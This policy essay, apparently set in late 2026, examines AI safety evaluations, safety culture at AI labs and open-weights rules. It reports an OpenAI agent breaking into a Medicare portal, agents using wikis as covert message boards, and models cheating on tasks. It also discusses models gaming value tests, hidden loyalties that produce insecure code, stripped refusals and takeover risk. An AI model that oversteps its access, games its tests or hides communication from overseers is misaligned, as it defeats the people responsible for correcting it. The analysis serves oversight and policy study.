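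Safety-washing means using safety work to look careful without taking more care, and it depends on people confusing passing a test with being safe. Even good evaluations can be used this way. In NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters describes AI companies as presenting outside evaluators as a way to advance AI safely "without slowing its development". Companies can't keep that promise if evaluators find problems that take a year to solve. The useful questions about any testing programme are which results would make the company stop and whether anyone outside would know.

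### Who gets a model after it crosses a threshold?

A developer can still release a model after a safety evaluation finds dangerous abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level. It then limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

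Restricting access makes sense for survival because defenders can find and repair weaknesses before criminals have the same tool. But a danger threshold also distributes power, because the more dangerous an ability is, the fewer people have it, and the company chooses who they are. Davidson and his colleagues describe exclusive access to hacking abilities far beyond anyone else's as one route to a coup. In the invented example with four outcomes, if a restriction moves one percentage point of probability from extinction to human control, split between rule by a few and shared rule in their present proportions, expected value rises by 0.0015. Moving one percentage point from shared rule to rule by a few lowers it by the same amount.

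The restriction would be less worrying if it were temporary, if the company published its criteria for approving users, and if the approved users included rival institutions, such as hospitals, banks, opposition-run states and foreign allies. If the company approved only one government's security agencies, the restriction would protect the public from criminals but leave people more exposed to that government.

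### Giving outsiders a say

Testing could also spread power if people outside the companies did it. In October 2026, Anthropic began embedding outside evaluators, as it had promised. It gave six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

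Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared METR's employee-level access to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison slightly overstates METR's independence, because bank examiners answer to a regulator and a bank can't remove them, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

OpenAI's version is narrower. In November it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire, and Transluce, which studies how well companies test their models. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the work but says it falls well short of the employee-level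 access Sam Altman promised in September. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

The companies also influence their evaluators in less formal ways. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate its models, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide mentions an open letter in which evaluators objected to such ties and asked that anyone embedded in a company do no other major business with it.

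METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR model reports from March 2023 to September 2026, most of which depended on developers' goodwill. METR made 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested without the companies' involvement.

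A law could require audits of developers that would never volunteer for them. It could also let someone other than the company choose the auditor, set the scope and decide what happens after a bad finding. The White House accord of September 2026 asks companies to work with an independent auditor but is voluntary, and Amodei's call for compulsory audits was still a proposal in November.

Compulsory audits would move some power from companies to whoever appoints the auditors. Karnofsky, in an interview excerpted in *Quotes*, warns that giving a government an option is not neutral, because nobody knows who will be in office later or what they will do with it. Officials could press auditors to fail a company they disliked, as they could with the risk assessments for a national pause. Publishing the tests and results and letting several accredited groups repeat the tests would each make that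 harder, although it is easier to train a model to pass a published test.

### Testing for coups and for values

Most current safety tests check whether a model has dangerous knowledge or oversteps its instructions. Neither kind of test would catch a model that helped its owner seize power. A perfectly obedient model would have done well on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, but it could still help an official carry out a coup without overstepping its instructions, because the official could authorise every step.

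A test for coup assistance would measure when the model refuses people who are entitled to give it orders. Testers could place the model in a simulated ministry, gradually change its instructions from lawful to unlawful, and record when it refuses. They would also need cases where the model should obey, such as a real emergency with unusual but legal orders, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. They would have to test the versions that company staff and armed forces use, which may lack the public version's restrictions. A company's leaders could be plotting the coup themselves, so they can't be the only people who see the results. Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists concentration of power among the neglected problems, and a failed coup test would be one way to make that problem visible.

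Tests of a model's values would have to go further and cover what it would do with power of its own. Setting the pass mark for such tests is a moral and political choice. Testers can agree that a model shouldn't help make a bioweapon, but they may not agree about how it should divide a large surplus or treat animals, and whoever set the pass mark would shape the values of every model that had to meet it. Evaluation awareness also does the most harm in these tests, because a model that knows which answers its examiners admire can give those answers. The results might still help rule out the worst values, such as enjoyment of cruelty, which nearly everyone rejects.

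### What decides whether testing helps?

Evaluations probably improve the odds of human survival at present. They have delayed at least one flawed model and exposed behaviour that few leaders had taken seriously. They would lower those odds if passing became enough to release a model, models routinely recognised their tests, and companies would otherwise have waited. If a much more capable model escaped into real systems during a test, that single escape could outweigh years of useful results.

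How safety evaluations affect who shapes the future depends largely on who runs them and what is done with the results. Outside evaluators who can publish unfavorable findings make shared control slightly more likely. Thresholds that lead a company to reserve the strongest abilities for users it chooses make control by a few more likely, and this effect grows with each new ability that crosses a threshold.

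The effects of safety evaluations would be easier to judge if companies published which tests their models failed and what they did next. The Wall Street Journal's account of GPT-6.1 Astra did not name the two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor. Without such a record, outsiders can count the releases that a test stopped but not those that went ahead despite a failed test.

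## What does safety culture inside AI companies change?

Whether anyone reports a failed test and acts on it depends largely on the company's safety culture.

### Where the idea comes from

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. A group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in 1986, in a report on the Chernobyl disaster. Others soon used it loosely, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes that, as "an overriding priority", give safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance". Because the group expected everyone in the industry to say they already did this, it looked for visible signs of the right attitudes, such as whether staff follow a procedure when a quicker method is available.

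Five of these signs carry over to AI companies.

| Part of safety culture | In a nuclear plant | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting without punishment | Managers treat a reported mistake as a chance to learn, though they still discipline gross negligence | Staff can report a danger to managers, the board or the government and keep their jobs |
| Authority to stop work | Safety overrides the production schedule when the two conflict | Someone other than the top executives can halt a training run or a release |
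| Incentives | Rewards depend on safety as well as output | Pay and promotion depend on more than releasing models |
| Outside scrutiny | Outside experts review the plant, and the regulator has its own powers and funds | Auditors can examine the company's systems and publish what they find |
| Candour after incidents | Staff report even errors that did no harm | The company promptly tells the people affected |

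Weak safety culture can contribute significantly to accidents in many industries, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*. No study has linked an AI company's safety culture to its risk of causing a catastrophe. Counting smaller incidents doesn't help much, because a company with a healthy culture finds and reports more of them. If two companies each had 100 incidents a year, and one reported 80 while the other reported 10, the more honest company would look eight times as dangerous.

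### Can staff report a danger and keep their jobs?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the broadest ratings of company practice. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, so it isn't a neutral judge. Some of the evidence is also self-reported through a company survey. In the previous edition, only five of the eight companies answered the survey, according to *Fortune* (2025).

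The reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They found no clear whistleblowing channel at the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. OpenAI's October dismissals, whose cause is disputed, happened too late for the index to cover, but may make other staff more cautious about talking to outside evaluators.

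The law protects some of these people. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids frontier developers from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but it covers only those whose job includes assessing or managing such risks. Other engineers would have to rely on ordinary whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report something illegal, and breaking a voluntary safety policy may not be illegal.

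### Who can stop the work, and what would it cost them?

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

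The change is reasonable in some ways, because the world may be no safer if a careful company stops while its rivals continue, and a promise that nobody expects the company to keep is worth little. But the new condition excuses Anthropic from pausing in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. The index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, which the reviewers called a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

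A company can still stop without having pledged to, as OpenAI did for 11 days in September. But that decision was up to its leaders, and the Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to remove their power to overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release against the executives' wishes. At xAI, they found no procedure for how crossing a danger threshold affects the decision to release a model.

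Formal authority may not be enough either. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it couldn't run the company without the staff who wanted him back.

The staff also had money at stake, since many people at AI companies own shares. Delaying a profitable model costs them money, and the loss is easier to see once the shares trade publicly. Zvi's *AI #195* notes that Anthropic was holding its initial public offering on the day the newsletter came out, late in 2026. It also mentions that Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone, had pledged to donate his equity, though few people will give up that much to make a point. There is little public evidence on whether AI companies tie managers' pay to safety, as the IAEA's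 advisers recommended for nuclear plants.

### How long did OpenAI take to tell Australia?

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

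OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first looked at the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it.

So OpenAI waited at least 29 days to report the break-in after learning of it. The EU's AI Act gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident involving the most powerful general-purpose models, and two days for the most severe incidents, according to Fortune (2026). The 15-day deadline may not apply to a break-in in Australia, but if it did, OpenAI would have missed it by at least two weeks. Fortune also reports that no US legislation required the company to disclose such incidents.

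At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted that the response "was not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned to inform people "even with partial information", and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in if OpenAI hadn't reported it.

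That admission counts partly in OpenAI's favour, because the company searched its old records and disclosed something nobody else had noticed. It also means that outsiders learn about such incidents mostly when a company chooses to tell them. Much of what OpenAI told Australia came from its own investigation, including the assurance that it had found no sign of access to patients' records. OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and is spending over $500,000 a day searching for more. Anthropic was also reporting on itself when it told the same hearing that it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none.

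In another case, OpenAI did not acknowledge until after a Reuters investigation that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report incidents. In November the government said it would create that duty and a new regulator, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no rule or start date and only call on officials to consider deadlines.

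### What do promises and ratings show?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. A board committee could give someone other than the executives authority to stop work. OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that the committee would also need staff support.

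The ratings were low before the accord. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports grades of 2.66 out of 4 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. No company scored above C− on plans for preventing an existential catastrophe. The index mostly measures policies, published research and test results, so a company could improve its grade without much change in how staff behave under pressure. The evidence also predates the attack on Hugging Face and the disclosures that followed, so the grades don't reflect how the companies handled them or whether they have improved since.

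Testing models measures what a company produces more directly, but it doesn't measure the company's culture. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, published independent test results in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes to cheat on 0.8% of tasks, and two Anthropic models cheated on 4.1%. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on 62.8%, although the company ranked third in the index. Google's newer Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text they processed. Culture may well affect these results, but so do a model's size, age and purpose.

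### Can a careful company stay careful while racing?

Safety work slows a company down unless it also improves the product, and people in the field call this slowdown the safety tax. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that a company can get large benefits from safety work that slows it down only a little. His example was classifiers that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous answers. Rivals may copy such measures if the slowdown is small enough.

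In a simple model of the tax, a careful company gives up a share t of its speed while its rival gives up nothing. The rival then gains t months of progress on the company every month, so a lead of L months lasts L ÷ t months.

| Share of speed given up (t) | How long a 3-month lead lasts | How long a 6-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 months | 120 months |
| 10% | 30 months | 60 months |
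| 25% | 12 months | 24 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 100% (a full stop) | 3 months | 6 months |

Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now used a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to improve alignment. If that slowed the company by 10% compared with a rival, a three-month lead would last two and a half years. The slowdown may be smaller, since alignment work also helps models follow instructions, which customers want. But if researchers found a flaw that took half the company's effort to fix, the same lead would last six months.

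A company can therefore stay careful while racing if safety measures take little time and money, but not for long if they take a lot. Karnofsky's argument is strongest for measures that rivals copy, because a measure every company adopts doesn't make any of them fall behind. The index's reviewers called the industry's efforts on existential safety, including Anthropic's classifiers, "entirely inadequate". Karnofsky thinks the risk can't become low unless governments make everyone follow the same rules.

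### Who inside the company can direct its best models?

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. So people inside an AI company can use versions of a model that nobody outside can. Hidden loyalties and exclusive access, two of the routes to a coup that Davidson and his colleagues describe, could begin inside such a company.

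Safety culture affects whether an executive could take either route alone. A company could require two people to approve any use of an unrestricted model, and send a record of every instruction to someone the executive can't dismiss. It could also protect the training process from tampering, one of the projects Karnofsky wants people to take on. The same checks would help against a misaligned AI that had taken over an executive's account.

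Staff who feel safe reporting a plot are another check. Suppose a plot needs the help of ten employees, and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance of reporting to 5%, the chance that nobody reports it rises to about 60%. These numbers are invented, and real plotters would choose people they trusted, which would make secrecy more likely in both cases.

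This check will weaken as AI does more of the work. If the plot needed only two employees, each with a 20% chance of reporting it, it would stay secret 64% of the time. MacAskill makes a similar point about researchers, who can now influence which company leads by moving to a more responsible employer. He expects them to lose most of that influence once AI can do machine learning research. Whistleblower protections are therefore worth more if they take effect before then, and companies will also need checks that don't depend on having many employees.

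A strong sense of mission could make staff slower to suspect their company's leaders, and more willing to accept secrecy or exceptions to the rules, because they believe the company is the responsible one. The IAEA's advisers wanted nuclear plant staff to have a "questioning attitude" towards their work. In an AI company, that should include questioning who gives the models their instructions.

### Should responsible people try to gain power?

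In Forethought's essay on practical measures, MacAskill argues that the outcome may depend heavily on who makes the key decisions while AI is improving rapidly. He wants these decision-makers to be cooperative, humble, competent and morally serious, and to act for everyone instead of seeking power for themselves. Investors and customers can favour companies run by such people, journalists can expose the others, and voters can choose better governments.

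His main reason is that better decision-makers would handle many problems better at once. He and Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future may be a product of how well people handle several separate challenges, so that failing at one would destroy the value of succeeding at the others. Suppose different people handle three challenges, each with an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that all three go well is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If one person instead made all the decisions, and would get either all of them right or all of them wrong, a 40% chance of being right would be much better overall, though worse for each challenge taken separately.

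That example favors a single ruler, but it leaves a lot out. Few people get everything right or everything wrong, and people who share power can correct one another's mistakes. It also assumes that the worst possible result is worth zero. If a ruler could create something much worse than nothing, letting one person make every decision would also make the worst outcomes more likely.

MacAskill himself raises objections to seeking a larger share of power for one's own values. People who do this provoke opposition, while people who try to make everyone better off find allies. Someone who didn't know which group they would belong to would prefer the second approach. Those who gain power may also behave worse than they expected, or be wrong about who is responsible. And if people's moral views could improve through argument, it would be better for many views to keep some influence. He doesn't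 think these objections settle the matter, since movements such as abolitionism had to build influence before they could change anything. But he prefers winning influence through public argument, empowering other people and creating systems that spread power.

People also struggle to agree on which company is responsible. Anthropic came first in the index, but the reviewers criticised its military work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had abandoned earlier bans on military uses. Some people see supplying a democratic country's armed forces as responsible, while others see it as a step towards concentrated power.

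### Do careful companies speed up the race?

According to 80,000 Hours, critics of Anthropic think its efforts to stay at the frontier encourage the AI race, which may cancel out much or all of the good its research does. Karnofsky replies that too many people in AI don't want to slow down, because they either don't believe in the risks or accept them. He expects that if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, progress would slow only slightly and the remaining companies would welcome the news.

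Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife is its co-founder and president. His reply deals mainly with the loss of skilled workers, and less with how hard a strong competitor pushes its rivals. Zvi mentions that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored three points higher than OpenAI's newest model on one capability index, so Anthropic is doing more than keeping up. Altman's and Musk's support for Amodei's idea of pacing suggests that some leaders might accept a slower race if others did, although it is easy for them to voice support.

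The disagreement depends on whether a careful company's safety advantage outweighs the danger it adds by speeding up the race. As an invented example, suppose humanity has an 85% chance of staying in control if a careful company is the first to build superintelligence, and a 75% chance if any other company is. If the careful company has a 30% chance of getting there first, its presence raises the overall chance from 75% to 78%, before counting its effect on the race. Its presence does harm if the faster race lowers the overall chance by more than three points. If racing also halved the careful company's advantage, a drop of more than 1.5 points would be enough.

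### When does a strong safety culture do harm?

Better safety culture probably improves the odds of human survival a little, mostly by exposing problems sooner and making it easier to act on them. It could lower those odds if a company's reputation for care led governments to think binding rules were unnecessary, or if trying to lead responsibly sped up the AI race enough to outweigh the benefits of that care.

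Safety culture improves the trajectory if its checks also apply to executives, and worsens it if people trust a careful company's leaders so much that nobody checks them. By the same arithmetic as for export controls, a careful company that made rule by AI less likely would still do harm overall if its success shifted nearly as much probability from shared rule to rule by a few. The companies that most deserve trust may therefore be those that accept limits they can't later remove, such as a legal duty to report incidents and auditors they can't dismiss.

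## What do open-weights rules change?

Open-weights rules determine which models' weights developers may publish, and how soon. Auditors and incident-reporting laws can restrain a company only while it controls its model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's permission or knowledge.

### What publishing weights allows

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways in which open models differ from closed ones. More people can use them, and users can adapt them and run them on their own computers. The developer can't withdraw them or see what people do with them. The first three bring most of the benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and a scientist can repeat an experiment after the developer stops supporting the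 model.

The last two bring most of the danger. A developer can take down its download page, but it can't delete the copies people already have, which they can pass on. Limits on who may have the weights don't hold for long either. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved users in February 2023, and the weights soon leaked to the public.

Safeguards on an open model are also weaker than the ones a company operates itself. A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own computers, so it can filter requests and ban abusive users. If it publishes the weights, the main protection left is whatever it trained into the model, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who has the weights can undo that training. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that refusals hardly hindered testers who tried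 two leading open models on hacking tasks. Safeguards on closed models fail too, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, but the company can fix the weakness or cut off access.

A developer can also weaken the model itself before publishing it. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026. Anyone who defeats the safeguards of such a model gets a less capable model, although someone with enough data and chips might be able to restore the ability through training.

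### From bans to promotion

Governments can do anything from forbidding publication to paying for it. The effects in the table are judgements.

| Policy | What it does | Effect on survival | Effect on who holds power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban above a threshold | Forbids publishing models above a set capability or amount of training | Most protective, if other countries do the same | Leaves the best models with a few companies and states |
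| Review before release | Tests the model on the assumption that users will defeat its safeguards | Stops some dangerous models, but a wrong approval is permanent | Gives the reviewer a veto |
| Staged release | Gives defenders access first and publishes the weights later | Gives defenders time to repair weaknesses | Spreads power, but later |
| No special rule | Leaves the decision to the developer | Depends on how careful the least careful developer is | Spreads power for as long as developers choose to publish |
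| Promotion | Pays for open releases or requires them | Adds risk as models improve | Spreads power furthest, with some influence for whoever pays |

The United States mostly leaves open models alone. In August 2026 the White House showed companies a plan for testing the most capable models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), from the Chinese state news agency, adds that officials might still review an open model that made a leap in capability. Companies submit models voluntarily, and the White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). The exemption makes sense as long as open models are weaker than closed ones, but it covers the only models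 that a company can't take back after a bad release.

American officials worry more about whose open models people use. According to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, they were considering a rule requiring companies to disclose publicly when they use Chinese models. They have done less to promote American alternatives. The White House's August list of 15 critical technologies includes crypto but not open-weight AI, as Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law, in exchange for regularly publishing capable models that have passed independent risk evaluations.

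China both promotes open models and wants to control them. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called on the world to "encourage open source", but in the same speech he asked for AI to stay secure and controllable, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. In October the government proposed export controls that would cover the weights of China's leading models. According to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the controls would apply to models that reach 10²⁶ FLOP of training, two trillion parameters, or the world's top ten on relevant rankings. Foreigners could still use the models through websites and apps. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a somewhat narrower rule, which covers large models only if they were trained on data that Beijing considers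 important. It also reports that open-source exports could get automatic licences. If so, the rule might change little at first, but officials could later stop granting the licences.

The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its duties, though not if they pose systemic risk.

### How much harm does an open model add?

An open model that gives dangerous answers may not add any danger if people could get the same answers elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues therefore focus on **marginal risk**, the harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines or other tools. Their method has six steps. Analysts name the threat and who would carry it out, estimate how much of the harm already happens, and describe existing defences. They then look for evidence that open models add to the harm, assess how easily people could defend against the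 addition, and state their assumptions. Six of seven earlier studies of misuse skipped or only partly completed some steps.

The effect of open-weights rules varies a lot between harms. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues thought open models added little to the danger from software that searches for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. But they thought open models added a great deal to the harm from fake sexual images of real people, because users could tailor a model to a particular victim and run it on a laptop.

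Their reassuring view of hacking assumed that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. By late 2026 that assumption looked weaker. *Open-weight models*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which the open model GLM-5.3 was given security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Ding and Anderson also report the security company CrowdStrike's finding that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. That shows real misuse, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without the model.

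Comparing each release with what came before can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If ten releases in a row each raised the chance of a successful attack by 10% over the one before, each would look nearly harmless, but together they would multiply the chance by about 2.6. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on release day can't show how much harm users will do after modifying the model. It recommends the strictest checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones.

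Marginal risk in this sense covers only misuse. Kapoor and colleagues set aside AI takeover, a risk that publishing weights can both raise and lower. If a published model began to spread or attack on its own, no developer could switch off every copy. But some safety research, including work at AISI, needs the weights, and researchers outside the companies can often get them only from open models.

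### The biology trial

The most careful test of marginal risk in biology is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

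Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI got further through the steps of most tasks, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

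The models were closed, but their safety classifiers were off, so the result is a fair guide to how much an open model of the same ability would have helped. On Epoch AI's capability score, which combines many test results, the open model Kimi K2.5, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, was slightly above OpenAI's o3 and well above Claude Opus 4, both of which participants could use. So the trial suggests that the open models available at the start of 2026 gave beginners modest help at most. It is much weaker evidence about the open models of late 2026, and little evidence about people who already have laboratory skills.

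### How far behind are open models?

How long the trial stays relevant depends on how quickly open models reach each new level of ability. Estimates of how far they lag behind the best closed models range from about three to ten months.

| Source and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
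| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag may be longer, because *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which developers can't train for. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test in which CAISI and AISI reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3, a newer open model. AISI also warned that its results don't predict whether open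 models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

If closed companies paused and open developers continued at their usual speed, open models would catch up within months, even from eight months behind, and they would lack dependable safeguards. By the earlier rule for a leader and its rival, a lag of four to seven months would last through a year's pause only if open developers slowed to between a third and three-fifths of their usual speed. They might slow somewhat, since they would have fewer new closed models to learn from. But Chinese companies build most of the leading open models, and an American pause wouldn't bind them.

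A short lag also weakens compute thresholds. The open model Kimi K2.5 scored almost as high as GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and speculatively estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. If both estimates are right, Kimi K2.5 used less than a tenth of GPT-5's training compute. It would also fall below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

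Defenders also get little time, since AISI treats the lag as the head start that early access to closed models gives them. If hospitals needed a year to repair their systems (an invented figure), a staged-release rule would have to hold back weights for five to eight months beyond the lag of four to seven months. The delay would help where repairs are slow, but much less against the Firefox attacks, which exploit the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it.

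Open models are also cheap to run. A long simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

### Does openness spread power?

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on safety at OpenAI, argues in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* that no party, including AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. He compares the present with the 1970s, when hobbyists hoped small, cheap machines would free computing from the giant companies that built mainframes. He sees America's weakness in open models as a bad sign for decentralisation. But he concedes that AI is becoming more centralised, because models improve with more computing and so need ever larger data centres.

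The main weakness in the claim that openness spreads power is that large models take many chips to run. Kimi K3, a successor to Kimi K2.5, has at least two trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would fill the memory of about 25 H100 chips. A university could afford that, but very few households could. A company with 100,000 H100s could run 4,000 copies and do far more work with the same model. The models that Alibaba plans, with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, would need roughly 63 to 125 chips per copy. Smaller models help, since Epoch found in 2025 that models that run on a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open models are unlikely to reduce the dominance of chip and computing suppliers, though they expect more competition among businesses that build on the models.

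Countries also gain power when their models spread. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a congressional report on OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of the American tokens it handled went to open models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. OpenRouter's customers may be unusually willing to shop around, but its figures also miss companies that run open models on their own machines. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* notes that Rakuten built Japan's largest model on DeepSeek's, partly with government money, and that Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen.

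China has less power over these users than America has over chip buyers, because Beijing can't switch off a model that someone has already downloaded, though it can stop companies from publishing new ones. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without its weights in 2026. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft export controls as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply. Countries that rely on open models need someone to keep publishing new ones, because each goes out of date within a year or so.

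A model can also spread influence through its outputs. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. That would be a crude version of the hidden loyalties that could help a coup, and every copy of the model would have it. The institute wants American models to replace Chinese ones, so it has a reason to stress such findings. Anyone can examine published weights for hidden loyalties, unlike those of a closed model, but the methods for finding them are still immature. Users can partly protect themselves. DoorDash, for example, told the congressional investigators that it treats everything its models produce as untrusted.

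### Can a weaker open model check a stronger closed one?

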